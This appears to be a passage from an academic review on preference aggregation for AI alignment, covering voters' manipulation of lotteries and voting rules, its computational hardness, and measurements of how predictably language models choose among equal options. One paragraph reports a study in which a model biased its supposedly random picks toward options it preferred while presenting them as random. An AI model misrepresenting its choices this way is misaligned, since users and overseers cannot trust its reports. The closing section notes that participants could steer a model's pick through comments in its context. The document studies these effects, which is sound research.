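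Groups can gain a good deal by lying about their lower choices. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, restated here with 24 evaluators. Ten put x first, six put y first and eight put z first, and each group splits evenly over the order of the other two answers. Then x beats y by 14 to 10 and z by 13 to 11, so the maximal lottery always returns x. If the four people who rank z-x-y instead report z-y-x, y beats x by 14 to 10, which creates a cycle. The maximal lottery then gives x and y a chance of 1/4 each, and z's chance rises from 0 to 1/2. When the original contest is closer, such a lie can bring z's chance nearer to 1.

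Kim and colleagues want the output to reflect each group's share of the population, which random dictatorship does exactly. But developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of responses, which don't determine how many people rank each response first. If a third of the evaluators hold each of the rankings a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c and two thirds prefer b to c. The figures are the same if two thirds rank a-b-c and one third rank c-b-a. Random dictatorship would give b a one-third chance in the first population and none in the second, so no method that uses only the comparisons can match it in both.

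Their method instead uses upper bounds on the share of people who rank each answer first. To find an answer's bound, it compares the answer with each rival and takes the smallest share of people who prefer the answer. It then gives the answers probabilities in proportion to their bounds. In the example, the bounds for a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Lying can still help a group, but this limits how much. If a share w of the population puts an answer first, those people cannot raise its probability above (w + 1)/2 by coordinating false reports. A group of 10 per cent could therefore give its favorite a probability of no more than 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under a random dictatorship. If w and the bound for the group's favorite are both at most one half, the method also keeps that favorite's probability at or below one half.

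Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not strategy-proof in the usual sense. They offer what they call a weaker form, in which each group cares only about the probability of its first choice. Every group then does best to report that choice honestly but may still lie about the rest. This differs from Brandt and Lederer's weak standard. The method fails that standard too in general, because it relies on pairwise comparisons, treats answers alike and never chooses a dominated answer. Someone who also cares about their second choice may have reason to misreport their first, as person 1 does in the cycle.

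The experiments suggest that the gains from lying are small in practice. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much a single group could raise the probability of its favorite by lying. The average gain was 0.061 for RLHF, 0.012 for Nash learning and 0.0009 for a version of their own method that leans somewhat towards majority winners. They also trained a language model of about three billion parameters and measured proportionality and how often people would prefer its answers, but they did not measure the gains from lying in that experiment.

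Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues return to random dictatorship itself in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). In their setting, a model chooses between two actions in each situation, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features of the chosen actions. People report their weights. A model's impact is a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's expected welfare depends only on their weights and this list.

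A random dictatorship draws one person and deploys the model that is best for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule is unanimous and, within the class of utilities they allow, strategy-proof in the strong sense: nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever their weights. They also show that a single model can have the same expected impact as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as one likes. The developer then does not need to draw a person, because the model's own random choices give each person the same average welfare as the lottery would.

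The assumptions Wojtowicz and colleagues make also allow alternatives to random dictatorship. If utilities add up across situations, people can vote on each situation separately. When there are only two actions to choose from, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only schemes that must work for every possible ranking of the outcomes. The results concern the step from reported weights to a model, and they leave out how those weights are estimated from comparisons, where people could also misreport.

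In the three-person cycle, each of these methods gives every answer a one-third chance when everyone reports honestly, which is worth 0.633 to person 1. The table compares what happens under each method if person 1 instead reports b-a-c.

| Method | Chances of a, b, c after the lie | Person 1's expected utility | Protection against lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0, 1, 0 | 0.90 | Neither strong nor weak strategy-proofness |
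| Population-proportional method | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.70 | A limit on any group's final share |
| Random dictatorship | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | Strong strategy-proofness |

### What a random ballot costs

Random ballots can miss a good compromise. Suppose one person ranks a-b-c, another ranks c-b-a, and each values their favorite at 1, b at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. A random ballot gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while choosing b would give each 0.9. Gibbard's second corollary shows that this problem is general. If there are at least three possible answers, any strategy-proof scheme that shares power through a draw, rather than making one person an ordinary dictator, will sometimes return a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one.

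A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote. Brandt and Lederer cite a result that no strongly strategy-proof scheme can guarantee such an answer a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of answers. With ten drafts, the limit is one fifth. Gibbard's method of drawing two answers at random and holding a majority vote between them reaches this limit, because a Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn. But the method can return an answer that everyone considers worse than another, if the draw leaves out the better one.

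A random ballot can also select an answer that almost everyone dislikes. In the earlier example of a draft that one evaluator in a thousand ranks first and the other 999 rank last, a random ballot selects that draft with probability 0.001. If the other 999 agreed on their favorite, a uniform pick would select the unpopular draft with probability 0.5.

Whether one chance in a thousand is acceptable depends partly on how often the system draws. For a committee that votes once, the risk is small. A deployed model that made an independent draw for each of a million replies would give the unpopular answer about a thousand times. A designer can reduce this risk by removing unacceptable answers before anyone votes. This gives nobody a new reason to lie, because the restriction does not depend on the ballots. But once the ballots are in, the rule cannot use them to exclude an answer that somebody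 ranks first, however many people object to it.

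## The view that manipulation can be made too hard to compute

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost every single-answer rule, some participant can gain by lying at some profile, but they still have to find that lie. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a manipulable rule might be safe in practice because finding a false ballot that improves the result for the voter would take too long, even for someone who knew all the other ballots.

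An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally regard problems with such algorithms as tractable. A problem is NP-complete if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time and if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Below, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time and "hard" means at least as difficult as an NP-complete problem.

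### An easy search when ties favor the liar

Bartholdi and colleagues ask whether one person who knows all the other ballots can make a chosen answer win. For many rules, a simple procedure settles the question:

1. Put the chosen answer first on the ballot.
2. Look for an answer that can take the next place without overtaking the chosen one, and put it there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point no remaining answer fits, no ballot can make the chosen answer win.

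The procedure works for rules that give each answer a score, pick the highest-scoring answer, and never lower an answer's score when someone ranks it above more rivals. These rules include plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, and Maximin, which scores an answer by the number of people who support it in its worst pairwise contest.

In the earlier Borda profile, two people rank c-a-b, two rank b-c-a, and the fifth wants b to win. Without the fifth ballot, c has 6 points, b has 4 and a has 2. Putting b first raises it to 6. Draft a can go second, since that brings its total to only 3, and c goes last and stays at 6. The finished ballot is b-a-c, and b ties with c.

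Bartholdi and colleagues count this as a success because b is among the winners, which in effect breaks ties in the manipulator's favour. *Ties Matter: Complexity of Voting Manipulation Revisited* (Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, 2011) shows that a small change adapts the procedure to any fixed order by requiring every answer that precedes the chosen one to have a strictly lower score. In the example, if c precedes b, c cannot go last, and the procedure correctly reports that b cannot win. So no fixed order makes the search hard under these four rules.

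### Tie-breaks that make the search hard

Other tie-breaking rules do make manipulation hard to compute. Chess federations have broken tournament ties by comparing the opponents that each tied player has beaten. Under Copeland's rule, the same method picks the tied answer whose defeated rivals have the highest total Copeland score. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that finding a ballot that makes a chosen answer win then becomes NP-complete, although the winner is still easy to compute. Ranking x above y may give x another victory, which also raises the tie-break score of every answer that beats x. The manipulator can no longer fill the ballot one place at a time, because each placement may help a rival.

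Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon obtain a similar result with a selector that looks only at the tied answers. Some answers stand for conditions such as "x or y or not z", and others come in pairs that stand for setting a variable to true or false. If the tied set contains one answer from each pair, and these choices satisfy every condition in the set, the selector returns a special answer, provided it is also tied. Otherwise it returns the first tied answer in a fixed order. This selector is quick to apply, but a manipulator who wants the special answer may have to solve an NP-complete logic problem.

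This tie-break makes Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and Maximin hard to manipulate. Plurality stays easy to manipulate under any quickly computable selector that looks only at the tied set, because the manipulator can try each answer in first place. If the selector may also read the ballots, even plurality can become hard. The construction shows how much the tie-break alone can matter, but nobody would adopt it for its own sake. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon leave open which natural tie-breaks would have the same effect.

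### Ties broken by a uniform pick

When a lottery breaks ties, the manipulator looks for the ballot with the highest expected utility. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon prove that this ballot remains easy to compute for every scoring rule, which is a rule that awards a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Their algorithm first finds a ballot that keeps the winning score as low as possible by giving the fewest points to the answers already ahead. The manipulator's best result is then either an outright win for one answer above that score or a tie at that score. To find the best tie, the algorithm goes through further answers in order of utility and adds those it can, as long as they raise the average utility of the tied answers.

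Obraztsova and colleagues show that the same problem is NP-complete for Copeland's rule and Maximin. In their proof for Copeland's rule, an answer w is certain to be among the winners and is worth nothing to the manipulator. Several other answers are behind w, and each is worth 1. If r of them tie with w, the manipulator's expected utility is r/(r + 1), so the manipulator wants as many of them as possible to tie.

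Some pairs of good answers are level in their pairwise contests. To reach the tie, a good answer must win every contest in which it is level, so the manipulator must rank it above every answer it is level with. Two good answers that are level with each other therefore cannot both reach the tie. The manipulator is looking for the largest group of good answers in which no two are level. This is the independent-set problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

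The difficulty can also depend on what the manipulator wants. Under Maximin with a uniform pick, finding a manipulation is easy for someone who values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, but hard for someone who values one answer at 0 and all others at 1.

### Ties broken by a random ballot

Aziz and colleagues ask how hard it is to give a chosen answer at least a certain probability of winning when a random ballot breaks ties. The problem is NP-complete for Borda's rule and for k-approval, which gives one point to each of the top k answers on a ballot, if k can grow with the number of answers. It is also NP-complete for Bucklin's rule, which finds the smallest k at which more than half the ballots rank some answer in their top k, and then picks the answer that appears in the top k on the most ballots. The problem remains easy for plurality and for veto, under which the answer with the fewest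 last places wins.

The proof for k-approval shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the Hall-set problem, which one can picture in terms of applicants and jobs. Each applicant can do some of the jobs, and the question is whether there are z applicants who between them can do fewer than z jobs. This problem is NP-complete, and Aziz and colleagues turn every instance of it into a vote:

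1. Every applicant becomes an answer. There are also an answer p, which the manipulator wants, a rival w, and a few fillers that cannot win.
2. Every job becomes a ballot. It ranks the applicants who can do the job first, then p, then the other applicants, then w. A further group of ballots puts w first. Before the manipulator votes, w leads p and every applicant by one point.
3. The manipulator must approve k answers. Approving w would make it win outright, while approving p brings p level with w. There are not enough fillers to use up the remaining approvals, so at least z of them must go to applicants, who then join the tie.
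4. A random ballot breaks the tie. The ballots that put w first select w, and the manipulator's own ballot selects p. A job's ballot selects p only if none of the tied applicants can do that job.

The manipulator therefore wants z applicants who between them can do as few jobs as possible. Suppose z is 3 and there are four applicants and four jobs. The first three applicants can each do jobs 1 and 2, and the fourth can do jobs 3 and 4. The ten ballots are one for each job, five that put w first, and the manipulator's own. If the manipulator approves the first three applicants, p is selected by three ballots, the two for jobs 3 and 4 and the manipulator's own, so it wins with probability 3/10. If the manipulator approves the fourth applicant and two of the others, only the manipulator's ballot selects p, and its probability falls to 1/10.

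With 40 applicants and z equal to 20, there are about 138 billion possible groups. Picking uniformly at random among the tied answers removes the problem. In the small example, p has a one in five chance whichever three applicants the manipulator approves, because five answers always tie.

The table lists the results for a single manipulator. STV repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places. Plurality with runoff holds a majority vote between the two answers with the most first places. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

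| Rule | Ties favor the manipulator | Uniform pick | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Plurality with runoff | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| k-approval, k bounded | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| k-approval, k unbounded | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Borda, Bucklin | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Copeland, Maximin | Easy | Hard | Open in 2013 |
| STV, ranked pairs | Hard | Hard | Hard |

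The manipulator can have any utilities in the uniform-pick column but is assumed to care about only one answer in the random-ballot column. For the common rules that Aziz and colleagues classify, finding a manipulation is at least as hard under a random ballot as under a uniform pick. This does not hold for all rules, because they also construct an artificial rule for which a random ballot makes it easier.

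### When the tie-breaker is the manipulator

The person who breaks ties may also want a particular result. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked whether computational difficulty could stop whoever runs a vote from controlling its outcome. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, extended the question to tie-breaking. Assuming that the manipulator knows every ballot is reasonable in this case, because the ballots are already in when a tie needs breaking. Mattei and colleagues note that American vice presidents have cast 244 tie-breaking votes in the Senate.

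| Rule | Where ties arise | Securing a chosen winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, Bucklin, Copeland, Maximin | Among the final winners | Easy |
| Plurality with runoff | Over who enters the runoff | Easy |
| Knockout cup, one entry per answer | In single matches | Easy |
| Knockout cup of any shape, repeated entries allowed | In single matches | NP-complete |
| STV, Baldwin, Coombs | At each elimination | NP-complete |
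| Ranked pairs | Between majorities of equal size | NP-complete |
| Veto removes half the answers, then plurality | Over who survives the first stage | NP-complete |

Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the answer with the lowest Borda score, and Coombs's rule repeatedly eliminates the answer ranked last most often. These rules are hard to control because an early elimination changes the later scores, so the tie-breaker has to plan a sequence of choices.

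If the tie-breaker chooses only once, from a finished set of winners, the problem is trivial because any answer in the set can win and no other can. Selectors in two-stage systems choose this way. A chairperson or language model biased toward one of the permitted answers can return it, so computational difficulty offers no protection against a biased selector.

A rule can be hard for participants to manipulate but easy for the tie-breaker to control, or the reverse. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every answer with a below-average Borda score, is hard for a participant but easy for the tie-breaker. The rule in the last row of the table is hard for the tie-breaker but easy for a participant, who only has to try every combination of first and last place.

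### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-completeness result concerns the worst case as the problem grows, and many votes are small. With three answers, a manipulator has only six possible ballots and can try them all under any rule whose winner is easy to compute. With ten answers there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check. A group of manipulators has more options, but ten people with equal votes can submit only 3,003 different combinations of ballots over three answers.

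Votes of unequal weight are an exception. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (2016) that coalitions can face a hard problem with just three answers. Suppose a coalition wants a to win under veto, and outsiders with a total weight of 15 have voted against a. Members with weights 6, 10 and 16 can succeed by putting a weight of 16 against b and 16 against c. If the outside weight is 17 and the members' weights are 6, 10 and 20, no split works, because either b or c gets at most 16 against it. Deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, but Conitzer and Walsh note that a standard method solves the problem quickly when the weights are small.

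Even with many answers, the hard instances may be unusual. Conitzer and Walsh warn that worst-case results could "lull us into a false sense of security", and they review evidence from rules that are hard to manipulate in theory. For STV, one algorithm finds every answer that a single manipulator can make win. Its number of steps grows roughly as 1.62 to the power of the number of answers, a factor of about 125 for ten answers. In Walsh's experiments, this algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of answers. Walsh also found that weighted coalitions could easily manipulate veto, or show that they could not, except in rather artificial, evenly balanced elections.

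Aziz and colleagues tested Borda's rule with a random-ballot tie-break on about 420,000 simulated elections, with up to 128 answers. An exhaustive search found the best ballot within an hour in all but seven of them. Between 2.2 and 3.9 per cent of the elections ended in a tie, depending on how the ballots were generated. In nearly 99 per cent of those ties, the best ballot under a uniform tie-break was also the best under the random-ballot tie-break. A manipulator could therefore solve the easy uniform case and use the same ballot in the hard random-ballot case.

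These simulations cover a rule that seldom produces ties, so they reveal little about rules that return large permitted sets. They also used random ballots rather than real people's preferences. Defenders of the view can add that the manipulator in all these studies knows every other ballot. If the search is hard with that knowledge, it should not become easier with less.

However, some of the hardness results concern only the best lie, and a manipulator may settle for a good one. In the example with applicants and jobs, suppose an honest ballot would approve w, which would then win outright. The manipulator could instead approve p, the fillers and any three applicants. This takes no search and gives p a chance of at least 1/10. The result for Copeland's rule with a uniform pick also concerns only the best lie. STV and the chess tie-break offer more protection in theory, because it is hard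 to compute whether the chosen answer can win at all.

Manipulation is easy to compute under the first-choices rule. The permitted set depends only on who ranks which answer first, so if the selector looks only at that set, two ballots with the same first choice have the same effect. Person 1 in the running example therefore needs to compare only three ballots, and someone choosing among a thousand drafts would compare a thousand. The rule passes Kelly's and Fishburn's tests, but when the selector is a known fixed order or a uniform pick, a participant who knows the other ballots can find the best lie almost immediately.

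## Whether a language model's pick can be predicted

People's incentive to report honestly depends partly on whether the selector is unknown, follows a known order or is a fair lottery. Nobody designs a policy model to be any of these, so we have to measure which one it resembles. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that models choose unevenly between equally good options, in patterns that differ from model to model. A policy model therefore looks more like a lottery with unequal odds than an unknown selector, and some models come close to following a fixed order.

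### How a model picks

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score s(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The system then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the system should always produce the most likely token.

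Suppose a system lists drafts a and c and asks the model to reply with A or C, and A's score is 0.5 higher than C's. The model then writes A 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 per cent at 0.5 and 99.3 per cent at 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the pick nearly certain but doesn't change which draft is more likely. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the system samples the reasoning too, and the scores of A and C depend on that reasoning.

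Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work at Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation to batching, in which servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change how the computer groups its additions, so a participant's result may depend slightly on how busy the server is.

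These differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them in four small models on competition mathematics. The probability of the most likely token typically varied by 0.003 to 0.006 in a common low-precision number format, and by less than 0.001 in a more precise one. Such variation can change the output at temperature zero only when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. It does little to protect honest reporting, because a participant who knows that the model finds a and c almost equally likely already knows enough to judge whether many lies would help.

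### Picks that should be random

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 choices between equivalent options, such as heads or tails. They told each model to choose at random, suppressed its written reasoning and repeated every choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. Their randomness index is 1 if a model picks all the options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The table shows each model's average index on the 100 text-only tasks and how often the more frequent side came up in simulated coin tosses.

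| Model | Index, English | Index, Chinese | More frequent side, English | More frequent side, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 64% | 98% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 68% | 74% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 94% | 96% |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 70% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 100% | 96% |

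With two options, an index of 0.6 corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15, and an index of 0.11 to about 98.5 to 1.5. If a fair coin is tossed 50 times, there is about a one in fifteen chance that 64 per cent or more of the tosses land on the same side. The least uneven results here could therefore be luck, but most of the results could not.

A model's pick can remain predictable even when the prompt gives explicit odds. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum made almost no difference.

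A developer who wants a model to carry out random-ballot selection in the running example would need it to return a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. If the model behaved as in these tests, it would nearly always return a, the draft with the most first places. The composite rule would then be close to plurality, which fails even Kelly's test. Yang and Zhang mention that some models produce the right frequencies when a user explicitly asks them to write code for the draw, but do not show the data.

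Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, came closer to testing a selector. They asked models to settle a debate among friends by picking one of two weekend activities completely at random. The experiment used 10,000 pairings from a list of 100 activities. In separate conversations, each model scored every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer).

GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often the model picked it. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could read a precise clock and to 0.14 when it could use a fair coin toss. With the clock, the model often decided what the reading would mean only after seeing it. Models mostly presented their picks as random, so a participant who relied on their explanations would miss the pattern. But a participant could predict the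 pick by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to score the permitted answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their maximum reasoning effort. This is the best evidence that a model can choose without favoring the options it scores highly, but it does not rule out other biases, such as favoring whichever activity comes first.

A model's habit may also depend on the wording of the question. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned 4,442 topics into requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and made each request 30 times, without listing any options. Anthropic's Sonnet-5 gave the same answer more than 65 per cent of the time for 77.7 per cent of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 54.5 per cent.

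They then placed each question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One small open model had named the monarch every time and still did so in 93 per cent of the scenarios. When the same model picked a random number, the share of 42s fell from 73 to 13 per cent. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong habits persisted in the scenarios. To predict a pick, participants therefore need to know roughly what prompt the system uses, which is easier if it puts every decision into the same template.

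Vo and colleagues also compared successive versions of an open model, Olmo-3-7B. The share of requests with one dominant answer rose from 17.8 per cent after the first stage of training to 51.5 per cent after the last. Most of the predictability therefore came from the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Models often repeat themselves when nobody asks for randomness, too. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested each model five times on each of its strategic-game scenarios, at a temperature of 1. All five answers agreed in 92.7 per cent of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 45.4 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2. A game can give a model a reason to prefer one action, so these figures may overstate how often models would repeat an arbitrary pick.

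### The order of the options

The order of the options in a prompt influenced older models' picks. According to *SCOPE* (2025), OpenAI's ChatGPT models and Meta's LLaMA models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku favored the last. On questions with a right answer, large recent models are less affected by order. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through all four positions and measured the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. For English questions answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points. But GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

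A selector that chooses among permitted answers usually has no single right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position affects choices mainly when the two options are close in value, as permitted answers may well be. The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas and found negligible position bias overall, with a mild lean towards the first position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that picks shift towards the front as the list grows. This is a concern for the first-choices rule, which can return very large sets.

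Shopping agents show a much stronger effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied their positions, prices and ratings. Their estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the top-left one 37 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 would buy it 11 per cent of the time. Equal chances would give 12.5 per cent. Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top, so measurements of a model's bias can go out of date.

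The effect of position bias on participants depends on how the system lists the permitted answers. If the system always lists them alphabetically and the model always takes the first, the selector is a known fixed order. If the system shuffles them before every pick, a model that responds only to position gives every answer the same chance. The selector is then a fair lottery, and person 1 in the running example still gains by lying.

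### Whether one model's picks reveal another's

Participants who cannot query the deployed model might practice on a different one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) challenged how that paper measured similarity. On the earlier paper's scale, two responses to the same prompt score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express quite different ideas. The models' responses still score above 0.8 two to three times as often as such pairs, so some of the similarity remains. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models and found that their responses share much of their meaning but differ in wording.

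The evidence is mixed on whether one model's choices from a list predict another's. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), two other models agreed with a Gemini model on 94 to 95 per cent of 240 choices between conventions, about nine times the rate expected by chance. But most of those choices came with a history that favored one convention, which gave all the models the same reason to choose it. Models differ more when the choice is more arbitrary. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the word "sun" over "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored "moon". In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the other two models. Practicing on another model is therefore a poor substitute for access to the deployed one.

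### What uneven odds do to incentives

To see how such habits affect honest reporting, suppose each draft x has a fixed positive weight w(x), which participants cannot change through what they write, and the model picks each permitted draft with probability proportional to its weight. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies tie-breaks of this form, which include the uniform pick as the case of equal weights. Barberà and colleagues used the same form for participants' beliefs, but here the weights describe how the model picks.

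Person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. They can enlarge the permitted set from {a, c} to {a, b, c} by falsely ranking b first. Let p be the chance that the model picks a from {a, c}, and q the chance that it picks b from {a, b, c}.

1. Honesty gives a with probability p and c otherwise, so it is worth p.
2. After the lie, the model picks b with probability q. When it does not pick b, the odds between a and c are the same as before, because their weights have not changed. The lie is therefore worth 0.9q + (1 − q)p.
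3. Subtracting p leaves a gain of q(0.9 − p).

The lie brings a gain exactly when p is below 0.9, that is, when the weight of a is less than nine times the weight of c. The weight of b affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one.

| Weights of a, b, c | p | q | Value of honesty | Value of the lie | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.633 | +0.133 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.800 | 0.817 | +0.017 |
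| 1, 1, 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.200 | 0.317 | +0.117 |
| 1, 18, 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.860 | +0.360 |
| 18, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.945 | −0.002 |
| 18, 18, 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.947 | 0.924 | −0.023 |

Person 1 can lose at most 0.1 by lying but can gain almost 0.9, so a rough estimate of the model's habits is enough to decide whether to lie. Person 1 may decide to lie even with no idea which draft the model favors. If person 1 considers all six fixed orders equally likely, lying gains 0.133 on average, the same as under a uniform pick.

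The threshold is higher for someone who likes b less. If person 1 values b at v, they gain by lying when v is greater than p. Someone who values b at 0.2 would have to believe that the model picks c over a more than 80 per cent of the time. That belief can be realistic, since many of the measured picks were at least that uneven.

A model that puts most of its weight on a removes person 1's reason to lie but may give person 3 one. Suppose the weights on a, b and c are 90, 8 and 2, and person 3 values c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0. If person 3 reports honestly, the permitted set is {a, c}, and a 2 in 92 chance of c has an expected value of about 0.02. If person 3 puts b first instead, the permitted set becomes {a, b}, and an 8 in 98 chance of b has an expected value of about 0.07.

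### When an extra option changes the odds

Real models do not keep their weights perfectly fixed. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with about 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They asked it to classify short texts and measured the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. With fixed weights, adding a third label would leave these odds unchanged. In their two main datasets, adding one typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. When they read the probabilities directly from a small general-purpose language model, the factor was 2 to 3.

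Person 1 can still have a reason to lie despite changes of this size. Suppose the model is equally likely to pick a or c from the honest set and picks b from the larger set a third of the time. Person 1 still gains by lying unless adding b makes c more than 2.3 times as likely as a. Jev's odds usually change too little for that, but the small model's odds sometimes change enough.

The odds can also shift in the liar's favor. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the average probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas fixed weights would have reduced it to about 0.49. The paraphrase took nearly all of its probability from the wrong label. If b resembles c, adding b could reduce the chance of c while hardly affecting a. These tests come from a small firm and concern questions with correct answers, so the figures may not carry over to arbitrary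 picks.

### What evidence would support the set-level guarantees

A developer who wants to rely on Kelly's test would have to show that participants cannot estimate the model's odds. The developer could run a forecasting test with the deployed system's prompt, settings and kinds of permitted sets. Forecasters would get whatever a participant could obtain, including access to the model, and estimate the chance of each permitted answer. The developer would then compare their estimates with the model's picks over many repetitions. Records of past picks would need separate treatment, because participants might use them to learn to predict even a secret selector.

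If the forecasters do no better than someone who always assigns equal chances, the model may be choosing evenly, in which case it is a fair lottery and person 1 gains 0.133 by lying. Or its odds may be uneven but vary between permitted sets in ways that nobody can foresee. Only the second case would support the set-level guarantees, so the developer must also check how uneven the picks are within each set.

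Even Fishburn's test requires that participants not know which answers the selector favors. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that participants could learn which answers GPT-5.5 favors by asking it to score them.

Even if participants cannot foresee the odds of each pick, they may treat those odds as equal and lie on that basis. An experiment could test this by giving people real stakes in the output and letting them submit false rankings. The language model would select the output for one group, and a known fair lottery would select it for another. If both groups lied equally often, the model's unpredictability would not have reduced lying.

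## Whether participants can steer the pick through what they write

A selector with fixed weights may favor some answers, but participants cannot change those weights through what they write. They may be able to influence a language model's pick, because it depends on the model's whole context (all the text it processes before answering), which may include what they wrote.

Classical selectors such as a fixed order or a random ballot can be written as t(P, F(P)), because their odds depend only on the profile P and the set F(P). A language model needs a third input and is written as t(P, F(P), w), where w is everything else in the context, such as the user's request, the developer's instructions and any comments that participants attach to their rankings.

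### Two routes of influence

A participant's ranking can change the permitted set, and their comment can change which output is picked from the same set. The theorems on set-valued rules deal only with changes to the set, so neither Kelly's test nor Duggan and Schwartz's detects the effect of a comment. A selector that uses the rankings can also respond to a ballot that doesn't change the permitted set, but there are only six ways to rank three drafts, whereas a comment can contain anything.

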